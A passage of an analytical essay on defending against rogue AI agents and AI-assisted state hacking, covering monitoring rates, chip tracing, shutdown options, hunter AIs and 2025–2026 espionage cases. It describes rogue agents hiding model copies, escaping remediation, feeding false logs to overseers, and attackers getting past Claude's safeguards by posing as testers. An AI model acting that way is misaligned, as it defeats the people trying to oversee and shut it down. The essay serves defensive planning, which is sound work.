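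The rule has no effect when the monitor misses an attack. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight every time, 12 sometimes and 20 never. If it caught those 12 half the time, a single check would find about 14 of the 40 attacks (35%). Ten checks would take ten times the compute and find about 20 (50%), and more repetition would add little. Defenders would need a different kind of monitor to catch the rest.

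They also have to monitor the right systems, which OpenAI failed to do in July. It has since expanded its monitoring, which now escalates concerns automatically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic announced break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

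### Tracing an agent to its chips

Defenders can act against AI agents through the chips that run them. The 160 data-center chips that run the 10-terabyte model in the earlier examples are in a building with an owner, a power contract and a list of customers, so investigators who identify the building know whom to contact.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis assessed the tools governments would need for this kind of control. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, or restricting chips at the data center. They gave their lowest rating, meaning that not even working prototypes existed, to chips that report their own location and to monitoring of consumer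 computers. In 2024, CNAS proposed chips that stop working without a valid license. It said versions of the technology already existed but would need hardening against tampering.

Spare compute could speed up the search. The world's 30 million chips would make 187,500 groups of 160. If an AI could review each group's activity records for $10, reviewing all of the groups would cost about $1.9 million. If the reviews wrongly flagged one group in a thousand, investigators would have about 190 false leads, few enough for people to follow up. Getting the records would be harder, because they belong to companies in many countries, and those companies have promised their customers privacy.

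Barnett and colleagues were much less confident about tracing agents outside known data centers. Investigators might follow an agent's internet address or use tools that recognize AI-written text. But Barnett and colleagues thought tracing might be "effectively impossible" if copies were running on home computers or a botnet.

An agent would need a fairly small model to hide that way. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the sites that could run a large model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train it. If a model that now needs 160 chips shrank enough to fit on one gaming graphics card, investigators would have to search homes as well as data centers.

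### What customer checks would catch

Barnett and his co-authors suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work websites. These checks would make it harder for an agent to rent servers anonymously and would give police a name to start from.

However, an agent can keep applying. If checks stopped 90% of false applications, 50 independent attempts would still have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one account. Checks work better alongside a limit on how many chips each new customer can rent, such as the eight suggested earlier. An agent that wanted 160 chips would then need 20 accounts and about 200 applications, which a cloud company would be more likely to notice.

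Identity checks don't catch stolen accounts, or people who open accounts on an agent's behalf. Colgan and his co-authors describe a harder case, in which a real company leases chips and adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates more credentials under the company's verified account, and sends the company false logs. The company would have passed every identity check, so the agent could be detected only by its behavior.

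### Cutting power, money and access

Colgan and colleagues rank responses, starting with the developer's own monitoring and ending with disconnecting a data center from the electrical grid. In between, a developer can revoke credentials or shut down its model, a data center operator can switch off machines, and authorities can order network companies to disconnect a site.

A willing data center operator can shut down an agent at once. Cutting the grid connection is useful only if the operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its systems, and even then it may not work. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If generators lasted two days and the agent kept its network access, it would have time for four doublings.

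The researchers conclude that US officials have no quick, lawful way to cut an agent's power. If companies refused to act, the most realistic option would be a court order. The researchers also concede that cutting power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to new hardware faster than authorities can find it and issue an order.

Blocking an agent's network access has a similar weakness, because authorities would have to reach many private companies, and a single missed connection might be enough to keep the agent running. Cutting off its money can be slower still. If a bank or cryptocurrency exchange froze the agent's funds, a cloud company that billed daily would soon end the service. But an agent that had paid for a month in advance could keep running until someone canceled the lease, and freezing funds wouldn't shut down an agent on stolen chips, because it doesn't pay for them.

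Revoking credentials works only if defenders know what the agent holds and how it got in. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, its security team also removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route to administrator access. But the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board, and the agents soon got out again. If the security team had known to look, it could have used spare compute to search the records for every route the agents had used.

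Some companies now sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one agent or a whole company account and block the credentials involved. This should help a business stop its own agents, but it can't revoke a password that an agent has stolen from someone else.

### Checking for copies before restoring services

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that responders must neutralize an agent before lifting the restrictions that contain it, or they will face an uncontained agent again. He sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts.

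| Class | What responders may shut down |
|---|---|
| 0 | Individual systems, up to a single data center |
| 1 | Cloud regions, parts of the network, autonomous robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure such as electric power, at catastrophic cost |

Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents such as AI systems caught in a feedback loop. If an agent resists control, he wants officials to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

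He suggests that officials move up a class when the incident is doing roughly more damage than the stronger measures would. That rule could be too slow for agents that are spreading. In the growth example, the agents may have done little harm after two days, but three days later they hold 10% of the world's compute. Officials would do better to compare the damage a shutdown would cause with the damage they expect if they wait, allowing for the chance that the alarm is false.

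Hidden copies are the main obstacle to restoring services. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its model among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that restarts it when the news suggests restrictions are ending. Suppose the agent cuts the 10-terabyte model into 10,000 pieces and stores three copies of each on separate devices. If owners wiped half of those 30,000 devices at random, all three copies of an eighth of the pieces would be gone, and the model would no longer work. With 20 copies of each piece, the model would probably survive the same cleanup, but the agent would need 200,000 devices.

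Whole copies are easier to hide because each fits on one large hard drive. If an agent hid 100 copies and defenders had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would have only a 37% chance of finding them all. To have a 99% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one. Spare compute lets defenders search more machines, but only machines they are allowed to access, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file.

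For this reason, Gruetzemacher wants computers to restart in a limited "safe mode" while responders check them. Replacing the hardware would be more reliable, but he doubts anyone would do it except after a near-existential disaster. Owners could also reconnect one isolated network at a time, so a surviving copy could do less damage.

Organizations that depend on AI need a way to work while it is restricted. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises them to plan for a sudden shutdown. If a hospital can schedule operations without AI for a week, officials can more easily keep the restrictions in place for that long.

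Gruetzemacher doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what it is, and says little about coordination between countries. His framework is therefore most useful once responders have identified the threat and control the infrastructure it depends on.

### An AI that hunts the rogue

Using an AI to track down and delete a rogue agent is the most direct application of the compute-majority idea. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers this option for an agent that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. The "hunter/killer AI" it describes would break into infected machines and remove the rogue agent while staying under human control.

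Vermeer doubts that a hunter could do all of this at once. A hunter that has to respect limits set by humans might lose to an opponent that doesn't, but one without those limits might go rogue itself. However, the hunter could have whole data centers, while the rogue would have to scrounge for compute. He thinks this advantage might make up for the limits if capability depends on compute.

Suppose the rogue agent in the growth example runs on 48,000 separate machines with one chip each, and its copies double every 12 hours. To stop its growth, hunters must remove about 2,800 copies an hour. If each removal takes 5.3 hours, as long as the fastest intrusion in AISI's hardest test, that requires 14,700 hunting agents. At $10 an hour each, they would need roughly 73,000 chips, or a quarter of a 1% defensive share. After three more days of unchecked growth, the agent would be on 3 million machines,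 and the hunters would need about 4.6 million chips, more than large developers could free by pausing research.

So compute could be enough if the hunt starts early and the hunters can break into the machines the rogue is using. Vermeer assumes that they can exploit the same weaknesses the rogue did, but a capable rogue could repair those weaknesses once it was inside. The hunt would take far less compute if one flaw gave access to thousands of machines, but it might be impossible if the rogue had closed every easy way in.

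The faster a rogue AI spreads, the more freedom hunters need to remove copies without waiting for human approval. If people spent five minutes approving each removal, the early hunt would need about 230 reviewers on duty at any time, which a large government could arrange, but the later hunt would need more than 14,000. A 15-minute wait for approval matters little when hunters have an average of 17 hours to remove each copy. If the rogue doubled every half hour, they would have only 43 minutes, and the wait would take up about a third of that time.

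A hunter with its own data centers also would not need the dangerous freedom to copy itself onto other people's machines. It could work on them remotely, so its owners would always know where to switch it off. It would still need legal permission to enter those machines.

At this scale, even a low error rate could do serious harm. If hunters inspected 100 million machines and wrongly disabled one in 10,000, they would shut down 10,000 uninfected machines, perhaps including hospital systems. The rogue AI might also persuade a hunter to change sides, and would then gain the use of the hunter's data centers. When investigators used an AI model to read transcripts of the July attack, the model often adopted the attackers' viewpoint, and a hunter would have to read its target's files continually.

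Gruetzemacher would use a hunter mainly to clean up after containment, because a shutdown can cut off a rogue's power or network faster than a hunter can. This is the more convincing use, since with the rogue contained, the hunter could wait for human approval and work with owners who had given it access. Its work would then be close to ordinary incident response on a very large scale.

### Three more drastic options

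Vermeer's other AI option is self-spreading programs he calls "digital vermin." They would fill infected machines with useless calculations to compete with the rogue for computing power. If they took 90% of that power and the rogue kept spreading at the same rate, they would set the rogue back by 3.3 doublings, or 40 hours in the growth example. The machines' owners would lose computing power too. A built-in kill switch would let people remove the programs afterward, but the rogue might find the switch and use it first.

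The goal of an internet shutdown would be to keep the rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. The US government's easiest target would be the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numeric addresses computers use, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its root servers are based in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an agent could avoid lookups by using numeric addresses directly. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some. A shutdown would also cut a compute majority off from many of the machines it was defending.

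The last option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the rogue's chips. Even if they destroyed chips, they would probably do so on both sides, and the majority's share of compute would not change if both sides lost the same fraction of their chips.

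| Option | Likely effect | Collateral damage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter AI | Could remove copies if it starts early and can get in | Wrongly disabled machines | May need as much freedom as its target |
| Digital vermin | Slows the rogue | Lost computing power on every infected machine | The rogue may adapt faster |
| Internet shutdown | Slows spread and coordination | Severe harm to finance, emergency services and infrastructure | Doesn't remove the rogue, which may find other routes |
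| Electromagnetic pulse | Uncertain damage to chips and power supplies | Widespread loss of power and communications | Other nuclear states may retaliate |

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. He considers the AI tools more promising than the others, though highly speculative. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, but expects them to be an important part of any response. His pessimism therefore applies to an agent that has already spread worldwide, and is a reason to act while the agent is still running on hardware in a few known places.

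### How prepared companies and governments were by late 2026

In July 2025, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. By late 2026, companies and governments had carried out some of its recommendations.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
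|---|---|
| Agree on a definition and on criteria for detection | Not in place; several competing definitions |
| Write escalation plans and practice them | Under way at leading developers |
| Consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers | In California's SB 53 |
| Track compute | Incomplete, as large-scale chip smuggling shows |
| Prepare fast, flexible containment | Partly in place at OpenAI; automatic shutdown still a goal |
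| Coordinate across borders | Mostly still proposals |

Loss of control appears in SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some companies' safety policies, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) provides some basis for a shared threshold. It defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, which is consistent with both SB 53 and the top tier of China's disaster plan. But responders would be acting late if they waited for harm on that scale, so they would also need earlier triggers, such as evidence that an agent was copying itself to outside servers.

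Companies have done more than governments. By October 2026, leading developers were reportedly writing contingency plans and running scenarios of a runaway AI (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). OpenAI had its 30-minute rule but still described fully automatic shutdown as a goal.

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a model took a risky action that its developer had not intended, as Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*.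 Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill would help most when a model is still running on its developer's own hardware. Colgan et al. complain that current proposals settle who may order a shutdown without explaining how to carry it out. A developer can follow such an order within minutes on its own servers but have no way to switch off a copy running on someone else's.

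## State-backed attackers and other misusers with large compute

A shutdown order is no use when the government that would have to issue it is running the attack or protecting the attackers. States can also own far more chips than a gang or a rogue agent is likely to get, so against some targets the attacker has the majority of compute.

### Compute by country

Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. With a world stock of 30 million chips, those shares would put 21.6 million in the United States, about 3 million in China and about 5.4 million elsewhere. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, put China's share at 15%, but it measured large clusters of chips, so the two figures don't show that China's share fell.

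China's biggest sites are also much smaller than America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's power capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and the types of chips inside from Huawei's sales. Their estimate is about 7% of the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

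The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

But 81,000 chips is close to the 86,000 that the money stolen from Bybit would rent for a year, and Huawei can keep using its chips after that.

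In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts the American compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1 and argues that the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else, since (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17.

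Epoch AI's shares imply a somewhat smaller advantage of about 7 to 1. The bigger uncertainty is how much of its compute each country would use. The table shows how many defensive chips the US would have for each Chinese attacking chip.

| Share of China's compute used for attack | US defensive share 1% | US defensive share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 | 72 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.4 |

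A government that commits a tenth of its country's chips to an attack can use more chips than defenders who have seven times as many but use only 1% of them for security. China is the example only because it has the second-largest stock of chips, most of which do ordinary commercial work. The United States also conducts offensive cyber operations, and a country it attacks faces an opponent with 72% of the world's AI compute.

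### What national totals leave out

These totals show where chips are, which is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude the cloud servers that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US export rules generally allow. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American hardware gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. An intelligence officer could run a foreign model on chips from a third country, in a data center in a fourth.

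Smuggling makes China's own compute total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, which would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute through 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China. If each H100-equivalent needs a kilowatt, that is at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range.

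Comparing electricity capacity gives a different picture of the balance of compute between China and the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, about 43% of the United States' 56 gigawatts. However, much of the Chinese capacity runs ordinary servers, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. Earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15.

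None of these figures reveals how many chips a government could take over in a crisis, or how many its intelligence services already use.

### Why a state can do more with less

A state can concentrate its compute on one target, just as an attacker can concentrate on one rarely searched program. If the United States spread 216,000 defensive chips, 1% of its stock, evenly over 1,000 critical organizations, and China used 30,000 chips, 1% of its own stock, against one of them, the attackers would have 139 times as many chips there as the defenders. Parrack's ratio of several defenders to every attacker would help only if those defenders were protecting the organization under attack. Defenders could move chips there once they noticed the attack, if the organization's owner let them in.

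States can also wait. 1.5 million attempts would have a 0.1% chance of getting through Lohn's 25 weak defenses. An attacker that made that many new attempts every month for ten years would have an 11% chance. Three more defenses would reduce that to about 1%, so patience alone doesn't defeat a well-built network if its defenses stay independent and well maintained. Once in, a state can leave its access unused until a crisis, as Volt Typhoon seems to have planned.

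Human spies can get past many layers of defense at once, and AI companies are obvious targets for them. RAND, a think tank, rates the security of AI developers on a five-level scale. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and many insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a December 2026 Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, relays a Financial Times report that the frontier developers are at level three or just below.

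A spy who copied a leading model's parameters would remove the defenders' lead in model quality without changing the number of chips on either side. Under the earlier low estimate, this lead makes each defensive chip worth 3.3 attacking chips. If the United States used 1% of its compute for defense and China used 10% for attack, the theft would cut the defenders' effective compute from about 2.4 times the attackers' to 0.7 times. Parrack accepts this weakness, calling the US lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can acquire most of it overnight. He wants developers to slow down partly to gain time to secure their models.

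A state's hackers seldom have to worry about arrest, and they don't have to fund their own operations. Some still bring in money, as North Korea's do by stealing cryptocurrency.

### Espionage with AI agents

The first well-documented state operation using AI agents needed almost no compute of its own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, labeled GTG-1002, used the company's Claude Code agent against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

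People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials, and deciding which data to take. Claude did about 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If each intrusion needed ten minutes of review for every four hours of AI work, one operator could supervise 24 at once.

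The operators got around Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. They mostly used standard open-source tools. However, people had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included credentials that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over the next ten days as it found them. Because the agents ran on the majority's compute, the company could read the attackers' instructions and cut off their access.

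By September 2026 the agents were doing more. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a campaign that matched the behavior of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It hit more than 20 government and defense organizations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI monitored whether security products had flagged the attacker's malware, and agents rewrote flagged malware to escape detection. The same attacker stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

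Anthropic also found an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces (Basu 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company published its most notable cases, so we can't tell from them how common such operations are. Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest model families, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities (Anthropic 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

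Later operations didn't depend on an American company's model. In November, researchers found an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, a hacking group with suspected links to Kazakhstan. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that the operator ran an open-source agent called Hermes, mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent gathered information, collected data and erased traces of the intrusion. The operator could direct it from a phone and had configured it to run some potentially destructive commands without prior approval.

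The most serious allegation came on December 4, 2026. US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach the networks of several US agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. Artex can attack many organizations in quick succession. China has long denied conducting such espionage.

| Made public | Suspected operator | Targets | What the AI did |
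|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Chinese state group | About 30; a handful breached | 80–90% of tactical work, with human approval of main steps |
| September 2026 | Russian-aligned | More than 20 organizations hit | Monitored detection and rebuilt malware by itself |
| September 2026 | Iran-linked | US naval forces | Helped with targeting |
| November 2026 | Kazakhstan-linked | Central Asian governments | Reconnaissance, data collection and hiding traces |
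| December 2026 | China-tied | Several US agencies | Automated parts of the attacks |

Other attackers have automated more of their work. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that a system called exploit_agent succeeded without human help but left noisy traces. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar use of many agents at once. A hacker's language or target country doesn't identify a sponsor. Anthropic concluded that sophistication also "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack. For example, two Chinese undergraduates were among the operators of a workflow that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

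If all of these attributions are right, the list includes Kazakhstan, which has a tiny share of the world's AI chips. A country's share of compute is a poor guide to whether it can carry out espionage on this scale.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Chinese AI labs have made capable models available to both attackers and defenders. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most of these labs publish their models' parameters, and that other developers had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

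Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but a spy agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no account to ban, and nobody else sees its instructions. Withdrawing a tool after its release also does little to stop its use. Artex's author withdrew it on October 8, but copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so hackers who download such tools can become victims.

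Open-weight models let defenders work without relying on American providers. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack after American models refused. A ministry in Central Asia that can't get into an American trusted-access program could read its own logs with the same DeepSeek models that Silent Lynx uses. Restricting open-weight models would take this option away from law-abiding defenders first, since spies already have copies.

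As with other defensive tools, though, trailing-edge organizations benefit only if someone installs and runs the models for them.

### When the overseer directs the attack

When the people who oversee compute are the attackers, that compute is on the attacking side, even if the AI is doing exactly what its owner wants.

A government that spies on its own citizens is the most common case. Anthropic's September 2026 cases included systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. This kind of surveillance takes little compute. Suppose a country has 10 million people who each write or say 5,000 tokens a day in messages and calls, and that one chip running a small model can process 5,000 tokens a second. The government could process all of it with about 116 chips, which would cost roughly $5,600 a day at $2 per chip-hour.

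The rest of the world's compute is little help against those 116 chips, which may be legal where they are. Foreign companies can refuse to sell the models, and phone makers can fix the flaws that spyware exploits, which protects everyone, including dissidents. But a government that can order a telephone company to hand over its records can monitor dissidents without exploiting those flaws.

An AI company's leaders could misuse even more compute. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few people might use AI to seize power if AI systems were loyal only to them, if they had hidden such a loyalty in widely used systems, or if they alone had access to the strongest models. If the head of a developer with 1.7 million chips, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, secretly diverted 1% of them, those chips could run 3,400 agents of the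 kind that solved AISI's hardest network. This assumes five chips per agent, the figure implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's $10 an hour.

Most safeguards against a misaligned model depend on the developer wanting to stop it. A chief executive who wanted to misuse a model might be able to switch off the monitors, approve the agents' access and dismiss the alerts. Rules that require several people to agree would help, as would logs kept by an outside auditor and models that refuse illegal orders from anyone. A cloud company could also cut off a developer that rents its chips, but this check doesn't apply to Google, which owns its chips.

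No company leader is publicly known to have used AI agents this way. The nearest documented cases involve copying. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. It says operators affiliated with Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak, through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these labs and so has an interest in making the accusation, though US agencies issued a joint advisory about the practice the same week. If the accusation is accurate, companies with large amounts of legitimate compute of their own were evading the majority's safeguards on a large scale.

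Criminals under state protection have the motives of a gang but are safe from arrest. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019, it said the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, had also been working for Russia's security service, the FSB. Such a gang could openly rent a data center in its own country. The government would know where the chips were but might see no reason to turn them off.

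### What defenders can still do

Takedowns need foreign cooperation, which can start or stop for political reasons. In January 2022 Russia's FSB detained members of the REvil ransomware gang at the United States' request, but the invasion of Ukraine a few weeks later ended hopes of more such arrests.

Without the host country's help, defenders can still expel a state's agents from their own machines and close the accounts the agents use, but they can't switch off the chips the agents came from. The sixth premise of the compute-majority argument, that defenders can remove hostile agents, therefore fails against a determined state, and defenders have to use their compute for prevention instead.

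The majority's compute is still most useful for hardening systems, by searching for flaws and monitoring. This works as well against a state as against a gang, but it has to keep working for as long as the state is interested in attacking.

Sanctions can make it illegal to pay a gang or do business with a company that shelters it, but they rarely stop an operation that a government funds. Evil Corp responded to sanctions by changing the names and types of its ransomware so that victims wouldn't realize they were paying a sanctioned group. Export controls limit how many chips a rival state has. They are the only one of these measures that directly reduces *H*, the hostile side's compute, though smuggling and foreign cloud rental weaken them.

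Deterrence is meant to change what the attacker wants to do. Suppose an operation is worth $1 billion to a state, and the victim has a 50% chance of identifying the attacker and a 40% chance of retaliating if it does. The state then faces a 20% chance of punishment, so the punishment has to cost it more than $5 billion to deter the operation. Shared tools and open-weight models make correct identification less likely. If the chance of identification fell to 10%, the punishment would have to exceed $25 billion, and a threat that large is hard to believe as a response to stolen emails.

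### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a more ambitious proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals' options would range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centers. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI superpowers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy.

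Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, gives reasons to doubt that last claim. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), she defines the balance as the value of an operation minus its cost, for each side, and argues that it exists only between particular opponents with particular skills. She thinks attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers have simpler goals, though causing a precise physical effect is much harder.

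Her main case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The worm only delayed the program, and Slayton estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. By analogy, stealing a developer's email may take little effort, while spoiling a training run without anyone noticing could take years of work.

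But Slayton also judged that each side probably valued success at about 100 times what it spent, so cost is unlikely to have determined what either side did. If an operation is worth 100 times its cost, it is worth attempting whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If defenders double the cost, that threshold rises only to 2%. A favorable exchange ratio therefore doesn't by itself prevent a state from attacking, and hardening has to make success very unlikely.

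The deterrence proposal could still partly work, because rivals desperate to stop an AI project may be willing to sabotage it even if doing so is difficult and expensive. But the threat of sabotage applies only to a bid for dominance, which states may define differently or fail to detect. It doesn't protect a ministry from spying or a hospital from a gang that a state protects.

If sabotage became normal, the compute majority's largest sites would also become targets. Colossus 2 alone holds nearly 4% of the 30 million chips in the earlier examples. A strike there would remove about 14 times as much compute as a strike on Horinger, so the side with more chips in fewer places would have more to lose.

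AI changes Slayton's analysis mainly by supplying skill. GTG-1002 used common tools and a rented model to do what once took a team of experienced hackers. Defenders can buy the same skill, but her point about bad management still applies to an organization that doesn't act on an excellent model's advice. The operations disclosed since 2025 fit her distinction between simple and precise goals, because most stole information and none is known to have caused large-scale physical damage.

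### Agreements between rivals

Negotiation has had some success. In September 2015, the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, although the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. No such agreement has covered ordinary espionage, which both countries practice and neither wants to give up.

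Governments may find it easier to agree on rogue AI, because an agent that nobody controls threatens the country whose chips it runs on. China would have its own reasons to shut down a rogue agent in Inner Mongolia, as would the United States in Tennessee. Each would still want proof that the agent was rogue, because a government could describe its own operation as an escaped AI, or ask for a data center to be shut down as a trick to disable a rival's defenses. Even without settling their disputes about spying, the two countries could agree in advance on what evidence to share and whom to call.
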